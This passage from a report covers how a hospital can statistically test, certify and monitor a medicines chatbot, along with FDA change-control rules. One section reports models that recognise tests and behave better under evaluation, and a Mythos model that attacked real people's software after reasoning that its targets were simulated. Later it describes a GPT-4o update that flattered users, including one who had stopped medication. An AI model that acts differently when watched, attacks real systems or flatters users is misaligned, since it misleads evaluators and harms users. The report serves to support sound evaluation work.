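The hospital might reach 3,000 prompts by writing 300 questions in ten wordings each. Rewording is worth doing because small changes can matter. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a finding that minor changes in syntax switch leading language models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. But an assistant that handles one wording of a question about ibuprofen correctly will probably handle the next, so the tenth wording adds less information than a new question would.

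Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the result for one wording is no guide to the others and 1 if all ten always pass or fail together. With m wordings of each question, the prompts are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent tests. If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 3,000 prompts count as about 545 tests and the bound is near 0.55%. If ρ is 1, they count as only 300 and the bound is 1%. A clean result can't reveal ρ, because it contains no failures to compare. The hospital has to estimate it from earlier tests that did produce some, or make the cautious assumption and count only the 300 questions.

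These corrections multiply, so ten wordings with a correlation of 0.5, marked by a grader that catches 80% of failures, give a bound of about 0.69%, nearly seven times the hospital's original figure.

### Questions unlike those patients ask

The bound applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the test questions. Suppose pharmacists write all 3,000 prompts about adults, but 2% of real conversations concern children, and the assistant gets a tenth of those dangerously wrong. Its failure rate in real use is then at least 0.2%, twice the bound, even if the test and the arithmetic were done correctly. No formula can correct for this, because the test contains no information about the missing questions. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the reliability of conventional software is also always specific to a particular environment, and that testers could not convert a figure for one environment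 into a figure for another.

Certifiers have begun to require this. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes how TÜV Austria, a certification company, audits machine-learning products. The applicant must define statistically where the system will be used, and the minimum performance must depend on the risk. The system then has to meet that minimum on independent samples from the defined setting. The auditors list inadequate definitions of the setting among the common failings. For a camera on a production line, the definition might be a list of parts and lighting conditions. The hospital can get closest by drawing its questions at random from real patient messages.

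Even a random sample contains few of the rare questions that matter most. If one conversation in 1,000 is about an overdose, 3,000 random conversations will include about three. The hospital should therefore test overdose conversations separately. If it tested 300 and found no dangerous answers, that would support a claim that less than 1% of overdose conversations produce one. Since overdoses come up in one conversation in 1,000, dangerous answers about them would occur in less than 1 in 100,000 of all conversations.

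### Comparing the model before and after tuning

To find out whether tuning has made the model less safe, the hospital needs to compare the tuned model with the original rather than put a bound on the tuned model's failure rate. For example, it could run the same 1,000 prompts on both.

| | Tuned model passes | Tuned model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Original passes** | 970 | 20 |
| **Original fails** | 5 | 5 |

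Failures have risen from 10 to 25, or from 1.0% to 2.5%. To judge whether this could be chance, McNemar's test ignores the 975 prompts on which both models did the same and looks at the 25 on which they differed. If tuning had no overall effect, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 in 25 tosses, in either direction, is

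2 × (1 + 25 + 300 + 2,300 + 12,650 + 53,130) / 2²⁵ ≈ 0.004

where the numbers in brackets count the ways of getting zero to five heads. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, and the hospital should conclude that tuning weakened the model on prompts like these. The size of the loss is less certain. The tuned model's failure rate is probably between 0.5 and 2.5 percentage points higher than the original's.

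Matching the prompts makes the test more sensitive. Comparing only the totals, 10 and 25 failures, as if they came from two separate samples would give a p-value of about 0.01.

A comparison that finds no significant difference doesn't prove that the model is as safe as before. If results had changed on only five prompts, four for the worse and one for the better, the p-value would be 0.375, which is compatible with no change but also with a noticeably less safe model. A hospital that wants to claim tuning did no harm should decide beforehand how large a rise in unsafe responses it could tolerate, then use enough prompts to rule out a larger one. A significant result can also mislead, especially when there are several tests. With four sets of prompts, each tested at the usual 5% level, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one will show a difference that isn't real.

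### Certificates with a preset failure rate

Levy and Perl want regulators to turn this kind of reasoning into a formal certificate. They object that laws such as the EU AI Act require high-risk systems to be safe without setting an acceptable failure rate. Under their proposal, a public authority would set the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of input changes the system must withstand, ε. The developer would then have to show statistically that the system's probability of failure is no higher than δ.

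The statistical tool, called RoMA, was designed for systems that choose from fixed categories, such as a car's camera deciding whether it sees a pedestrian. It works as follows:

1. The tester takes an image that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, for example with added glare, all within ε.
2. The system classifies each copy, and the tester records how much confidence it gives to the most likely wrong answer.
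3. The tester checks whether these confidence scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, a mathematical transformation may bring them closer to one.
4. From the fitted curve, the tester calculates how often the wrong answer would gain enough confidence to be a failure.

An extension called gRoMA repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system is certified if the total is at most δ. The test doesn't require access to the system's weights, and another laboratory can repeat it. On very small networks, where exact calculation was possible, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true values.

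Assuming that scores follow a bell curve reduces the testing needed, but it also makes the estimate less reliable. Suppose the scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a score of 0.5 would mean a failure. A normal curve puts the probability of a score that high, six standard deviations above the average, at about one in a billion. If the tester has run only a few hundred copies and seen no score above 0.35, that estimate rests entirely on the assumed shape of the curve in a region where there are no data.

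The margin for sampling error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is very conservative because it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For scores between 0 and 1, getting the margin down to 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million sampled inputs, compared with 3,000 failure-free tests under the rule of three. Levy and Perl use an automatic braking system with a target of one failure in a billion hours as an illustration, without measurements from a real system. A margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence would take more than 2 × 10¹⁸ inputs.

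The method has several problems with open-ended text. A patient's question has countless acceptable and wrong answers, so there is no single "most likely wrong answer" to score. There is also no natural way to define a small change. Changing "10 mg" to "100 mg" adds one character but should completely change the right answer. Finally, when researchers introduced random typing errors into text for language models, the confidence scores often did not fit a normal distribution, even after transformation. Levy and Perl accept that no formal certificate is possible in that case, but note that the estimates were still accurate to within 0.17 percentage points. That error is small for systems that failed about 6% of the time, but it is larger than the 0.1% that the hospital wants to claim.

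They suggest narrowing the task until the assumptions hold again. The hospital could do this for missed doses if the model only had to match a misspelt drug name to a row in the pharmacists' table. The approver could also adopt a preset threshold without the rest of the method. If someone other than the hospital fixes the acceptable failure rate before testing, the hospital can't decide after seeing its results that they are good enough.

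### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Engineers reached the limits of testing decades before language models. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight-control system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed, so testers with a single copy could expect to wait more than a million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they could expect to wait 114 years.

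Testing would still take too long if developers fixed faults as they appeared and extrapolated the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to six real programs and found that exposing the last fault that mattered would take tens or hundreds of thousands of years. The easy faults appear first, so each further gain takes more testing. Littlewood and Strigini analysed data from a command and control system in which almost twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long.

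Another approach is to combine several imperfect safeguards and multiply their failure rates. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 conversations and its filter misses one dangerous answer in 100. If the two fail independently, a patient sees a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations. But if the filter is another language model and misses half of the mistakes this assistant makes, the true rate is one in 2,000. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably in part because some inputs are hard for everyone. The hospital can't assume that its safeguards are independent, so it has to test them together, which again requires too many tests.

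Littlewood and Strigini concluded that an assessor who starts with no opinion about a program, and watches it run for some time without failing, should give it only an even chance of running for the same time again. If the medicines assistant gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 test conversations, the assessor should give it even odds of giving none in the next 3,000. For a service with 100,000 conversations a day, the chance of a first day without a dangerous answer would be only about 3%. An assessor with good reason to trust the product before the test can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from that earlier reason and not from the test.

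A good record with earlier models adds only limited support to a safety claim. By a similar calculation, if all ten of a developer's previous models met a target, the next one has an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it. This also assumes that the new model resembles the old ones.

Measurement can still be useful. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing against even their extreme target takes only about 16 days.

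Language models look like good candidates for this exception because they can be tested quickly, but grading the answers and finding enough realistic questions are harder. At one second per conversation, with 100 running at a time, the hospital could run 3 million tests in little more than eight hours, enough to support a claim of one failure in a million conversations if all the tests passed. Pharmacists would need 100,000 hours to read the answers, so the hospital would have to rely on an automatic grader, and nobody has 3 million different questions that represent what patients ask. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but observe that doubts about the testing software and the grader then limit what a tester can claim. They also deny ever having set a fixed numerical limit, since what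 testers can show depends on the system and the evidence.

For a question-and-answer product, careful testing can support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and may support 1 in 10,000. If the claim is 1 in a million, an approver should ask what besides testing supports it. For the medicines assistant, that support might be an overdose rule that engineers can check line by line.

### Leaked test questions

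A leaked question that the model has memorised does little to tighten the bound. If 1,000 of the hospital's 3,000 questions came from a public collection that the developer had used in training, only 2,000 would count, and the bound would rise to 0.15%. In practice the hospital won't know which questions leaked, so it can't calculate the correction without the developer's records.

The hospital can also cause leaks. Schweighofer and colleagues list data leakage among the common problems in their audits. If the hospital randomly divides last year's messages into tuning and test questions, the same patient's question about the same tablet may end up in both. Dividing the messages by patient helps, as does testing only on messages that arrived after the tuning data were collected. Reusing a test set causes a slower leak. If the hospital runs the same 3,000 questions after every change and keeps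 whichever version does best, it gradually fits the assistant to those questions, even though the model never trains on them.

Pharmacists can check for leaks by writing new questions that match the public ones in subject and difficulty. If the assistant fails 1% of the public questions and 4% of the new ones, the hospital should rely on the 4% figure.

### Models that suspect a test

Even when a test question has not leaked, a model can recognise that it is probably part of a test. Apollo Research warns in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that this ability increasingly affects tests for behaviour such as deception. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic's own investigations found that its advanced models Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 were the most aware of their situation among its recent models. Constantin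 reports similar findings for the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it detects a test. The hospital could then count only the tests that the model failed to detect. If the model detected 90% of 3,000 tests, 300 would remain, and the bound would be 1%.

It is much less clear how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blog post whose author calls the work tentative, describes a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

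In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, however, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially raised or lowered its score, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A model that misjudges a test's purpose may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

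Developers' own reports don't settle how well testing supports a safety claim. According to cheema, Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had influenced a real choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the choices better or worse. An approver reading that figure knows the test results are less reliable, but not whether they make the model look safer or less safe than it is.

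These findings mostly concern advanced models working as agents, and a small model answering a question about cough syrup may never detect that it is being tested. The hospital can check by running the assistant on real past messages and on invented ones about the same subjects, then comparing the failure rates. If the assistant does much better on the invented messages, the hospital should base its claim on the failure rate for the real ones.

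A failure should count fully even when the model suspected a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which an earlier Mythos model tried to attack real people's software during an AISI test. In repeated simulations, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If the medicines assistant recommends a double dose of warfarin to an invented patient, the hospital should count that as a failure, whether or not the model thought the patient was real.

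## Keeping an approval valid when the model changes

Test results apply to the product as it was on the day of the test. Within a year the hospital will probably have edited the assistant's standing instructions, updated its medicines database and retrained the model, and patients will be asking about new drugs. The approver has to decide in advance which changes the approval covers, who reports any others, and when the assistant has to come off the website.

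### What can change, and who finds out first

*FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists parts of a generative device that may change: the underlying model, prompts, retrieval, guardrails, orchestration logic (the code that decides which component runs next) and the user interface. The users can change too. The hospital's downloaded model stays the same until the hospital alters it, but suppose a neighbouring hospital has built the same assistant on a hosted model.

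| What changes | Example | Who knows first | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's model | The developer replaces the version behind the API | The developer | The developer gives notice; the hospital tests the new version before switching |
| The hospital's fine-tuning | Engineers retrain on this year's questions | The hospital's engineers | The hospital repeats all its tests and tells the approver |
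| The standing instructions | Someone adds "keep answers short" | Whoever edits the file | A second person approves the edit, and the hospital retests |
| Connected tools and data | A drug database switches from milligrams to micrograms | The database's supplier | The supplier gives notice; the hospital checks the answers |
| Filters | The developer loosens a filter on drug questions | Whoever runs the filter | The hospital retests the whole assistant |
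| The users | Parents start asking about children's doses during a flu outbreak | Nobody, until someone reads the conversations | The hospital adds questions to its tests or narrows the assistant's scope |

The smallest changes are the easiest to miss, because the people who make them may not think of them as changes. For example, an instruction to keep answers short could remove the bleeding warning from every answer about warfarin.

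### Change control plans

A maker can usually record small changes to an authorised device in its own quality system without filing a new application. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP), like UpDoc's, covers changes that would otherwise need one. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, although Covington dates the first ones to 2020.

The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), explains what a plan should contain. If the medicines assistant were an authorised device, its plan for yearly retraining might look like this.

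**Description of modifications.** The hospital would list a few specific changes, such as retraining once a year on up to 5,000 new answers that pharmacists have checked. It would state whether software or a person releases each update, and whether every user gets the same version. The assistant's intended use would have to stay the same.

The **modification protocol** sets out how the hospital would collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed beforehand. The test data must not be used for training. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original as well as with the previous one, which prevents a slow decline. If each yearly version were compared only with the last, and could refuse harmless questions one percentage point more often, the assistant could be five points worse after five years without failing a test.

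If a version fails, the hospital must record the failure and not release the change. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. That exception makes sense when a test computer breaks down, but it also lets a manufacturer explain away a bad result.

In the **impact assessment**, the hospital would describe the benefits and risks of each change, how the tests address those risks, and the combined effect of several changes. For example, retraining the model so that it refuses less often and simplifying the filter may each be acceptable alone, but together they could let dangerous answers through.

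The FDA's hypothetical examples show how narrow a plan is. In one, a plan allows the maker of a hospital monitor to retrain its model to raise fewer false alarms while detecting nearly as many emergencies. If the retrained model can also predict emergencies before they begin, the maker needs a new application to advertise that ability. In another, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings makes a change listed in its plan but judges the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it also needs a new application.

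If a manufacturer breaks its plan, the device would generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or seek a court order.

### Could a plan cover a different foundation model?

None of the FDA's six examples involves replacing another company's model, but the guidance doesn't rule it out. The FDA accepts changes to a model's architecture if the manufacturer justifies them. A manufacturer could plausibly get approval for a plan that allows a replacement if the model had a single job that software can check. Suppose the assistant's model only has to find the drug's name and the time of the last tablet in each message, and the pharmacists' missed-dose table supplies the advice. The plan could allow any replacement model that gets both right in 99.9% of several thousand labelled messages and passes the unclear ones to a pharmacist, because that test would cover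 nearly everything the model does.

Replacing the model is much harder to justify when it writes the advice. The FDA wants planned changes to be specific, and a new foundation model changes every answer at once. The protocol should also describe the training data and methods, but the hospital can't do that for a model another company hasn't built yet. A newer model also usually has new abilities. The maker of the monitor could choose not to advertise the ability to predict emergencies, but patients who chat with the assistant will find its new abilities even if the hospital doesn't mention them.

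This could change if the FDA adopts the benchmarks in its August 2026 discussion paper. According to Innolitics, the paper suggests retesting a modified device on the capabilities it had to demonstrate before sale, possibly under a change control plan. A manufacturer could then present the full set of benchmarks as its protocol for replacing the model. Until the FDA decides, a manufacturer should name the likely replacement and ask the agency before applying. UpDoc's plan offers no precedent, because it doesn't cover replacing the conversational part.

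### When the developer makes the change

If a developer replaces the model inside an authorised device without warning, the manufacturer is then selling a product that hasn't passed the agreed tests, and may not know it. The FDA asks in its discussion paper how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such updates. Arnold & Porter report that the agency is considering a range of controls for changes in general, from a note in the manufacturer's quality system to prior FDA authorisation. Prior authorisation works only if the manufacturer learns of the change before it happens, so the manufacturer has to rely on what the developer promises and what it can detect for itself.

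A hosted model can get worse after an update even when its developer has tested it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, and one user reported that it had praised a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, and the rollback took about a day.

OpenAI reported that its automated tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model anyway. It believed that a new training reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check.

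A hospital's tests could easily have missed the problem too. A model can answer every factual question about blood-pressure tablets correctly and still congratulate a patient who writes, "I feel fine, so I've stopped taking mine." The test set should include messages in which patients announce a bad decision, as well as questions.

### Pinning, notice and repeated tests

With version pinning, the deployer's software requests a specific dated version of a model by name instead of the newest one. Companies that had pinned an older GPT-4o through OpenAI's API kept that version in April 2025. But pinning keeps only the model the same, and the developer may still change its filters or the software that runs the model. In August and September 2025, for example, faults in Anthropic's computing systems made some of Claude's answers worse, although Anthropic had not intentionally changed the model.

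Developers eventually stop running old models, including pinned versions. Suppose a developer gives 60 days' notice and the replacement needs a new FDA clearance. If the review took 85 days, as UpDoc's did, the manufacturer would have no authorised product for at least 25 days, even if it applied on the day the notice arrived. Manufacturers should start testing each new version when the developer releases it, and negotiate a notice period longer than their own testing and the FDA's review combined. Innolitics also advises them to negotiate pinning and notice of changes now, without waiting for the FDA.

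A hospital with downloaded weights never faces forced retirement, though its model will get old.

To catch unannounced changes, a deployer such as a hospital can run the same questions on a schedule and compare the answers with earlier ones. In October 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether nightly runs would be enough to detect that a cloud company had changed a model without notice. Nightly runs would catch a large change within a day if the questions covered the affected behaviour. But a hosted model can answer the same question differently on two nights without any update, so the hospital should run the questions for a few weeks before launch to learn the normal range. If chance variation crosses the alarm threshold on 5% of nights, staff will get about 18 false alarms a year and stop paying attention. At 0.1%, they can expect about one every three years.

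| Measure | What it prevents or detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | A switch to a new model before the hospital has tested it | Changes to the developer's filters or computing systems |
| Notice period | A retirement that leaves no time to test the replacement | Changes the developer thinks too small to mention |
| Nightly run of fixed questions | A sudden shift in the answers, whatever caused it | Faults the questions don't cover; changes in what patients ask |
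| Pharmacists reading real conversations | New kinds of question and unforeseen mistakes | Rare mistakes, unless they read a great many |
| Software that compares answers with a record | Every wrong dose or date that the record contains | Advice for which there is no record |

These checks can also protect confidential information. The Paragon Health Institute, a health-policy think tank, describes periodic retesting in which the hospital doesn't see the manufacturer's code and the manufacturer doesn't see patients' data. It also recommends monitoring clinical results for devices with inherently unpredictable output, which would include the medicines assistant.

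### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it more closely after release. Innolitics, whose clients would benefit, proposed this trade at an FDA committee meeting in November 2024. Its argument deserves attention because a study before sale measures one version on one group of patients, months before launch. The manufacturer also pays for the study before earning anything, which can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues after the product changes and finds failures that nobody predicted.

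The American Hospital Association has similarly suggested that detailed monitoring plans, with extra controls where appropriate, could simplify clearance, according to 24x7.

The trade works only if the monitoring happens, and drug makers have a record of leaving promised follow-up studies undone. Lenz notes that FDA guidance already allows data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but says the agency has been reluctant to use this option. She adds that the FDA may need new legal powers for its monitoring ideas. MedTech Dive reported that when the FDA asked in 2025 how to monitor AI devices in use, patients wanted stronger reporting and device companies opposed new requirements. The companies were not commenting on this particular trade. But if the FDA relaxed its demands before sale and could not enforce monitoring afterwards, patients would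 lose some protection and might get nothing in return.

It also isn't clear who would do the work. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA's paper makes manufacturers responsible, with possible roles for clinicians, hospitals and insurers. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the publication that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but that in her experience "that's not always happening".

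The more serious objection is that patients bear the early failures. Trial volunteers know they are in a trial, and researchers watch them, but a patient who asks the assistant about warfarin on its first day of use may not know that evidence about it is still being collected.

The number of dangerous answers that patients receive before someone stops the product is roughly

conversations per day × rate of dangerous answers × days until it stops

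Suppose the neighbouring hospital's assistant has 1,000 conversations a day, and an update raises the rate of dangerous answers to 1 in 100, or ten a day. If pharmacists read 50 random conversations at the end of each week, they will take about two and a half weeks, on average, to find the first dangerous answer. By then patients will have received nearly 180 of them. Running 1,000 well-chosen test questions every night would probably reveal the problem by the next morning, after patients had received about ten.

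The approver can also work backwards from the number of dangerous answers it would tolerate. If the limit is five, the hospital has half a day to find the fault and stop the assistant. That is too little time to rely on monitoring, so the hospital would have to test the update before patients see it. If the assistant served only 20 conversations a day at first, the hospital would have 25 days, and pharmacists could read every conversation. A small launch makes the trade much safer. The FDA's small, clinician-supervised TEMPO pilot is a cautious version of this trade.

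Whoever monitors the assistant must look for bad answers rather than wait for reports of harm. A patient who stops taking a blood thinner on the assistant's advice may have a stroke weeks later without anyone connecting it to the advice.

Whether the trade is sound also depends on how often the failure occurs. If a product gives dangerous answers once in 100 conversations, a few hundred test questions will probably reveal the problem before anyone is hurt, so there is no good reason to let patients encounter it first. Any affordable study would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, and monitoring may be the only way to find it. Regulators could reasonably accept uncertainty about such rare failures at launch, provided that the product can be switched off quickly and a safeguard outside the model protects against the worst of them.

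### When to re-test, roll back or withdraw

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on what should trigger a reassessment. A deployer needs its own list of triggers before launch, because people under pressure to keep a popular service running will find reasons to delay a reassessment. The hospital's list might be as follows.

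| What happens | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| Anyone plans a change to the model, instructions, tools or filters, or the developer announces one | Runs all the tests before patients see the change |
| A safety authority issues a new warning about a medicine, or a new kind of question reaches 1% of conversations | Writes new test questions and runs them within a week |
| The nightly results leave their normal range | Investigates the same day and restores the previous version if it can't find a harmless cause |
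| A pharmacist confirms a dangerous answer that the previous version gets right | Restores the previous version at once |
| The previous version gives the same dangerous answer | Blocks the topic with a fixed rule, or withdraws the assistant if no rule can catch it |
| The logs or the nightly tests stop working | Withdraws the assistant if nobody can repair them within a day |
| The developer retires the approved version before a replacement has passed | Withdraws the assistant and sends patients to the pharmacists |

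To roll back, the hospital has to keep the old weights, instructions and filters as a tested set. A hospital that uses a hosted model can roll back only while the developer still runs the old version. The medicines database should normally stay current, since restoring last year's copy could bring back advice that regulators have withdrawn. The pharmacist on duty should have the authority to switch the assistant off without calling a meeting, and the hospital should practise switching it off.

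Restoring the old version doesn't help patients who have already received a bad answer. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider whether to run earlier patients' data through an updated model and tell people about clinically meaningful differences. After a fault, the hospital can similarly search its logs for the affected conversations and have a pharmacist call the patients it can identify, starting with those on warfarin.
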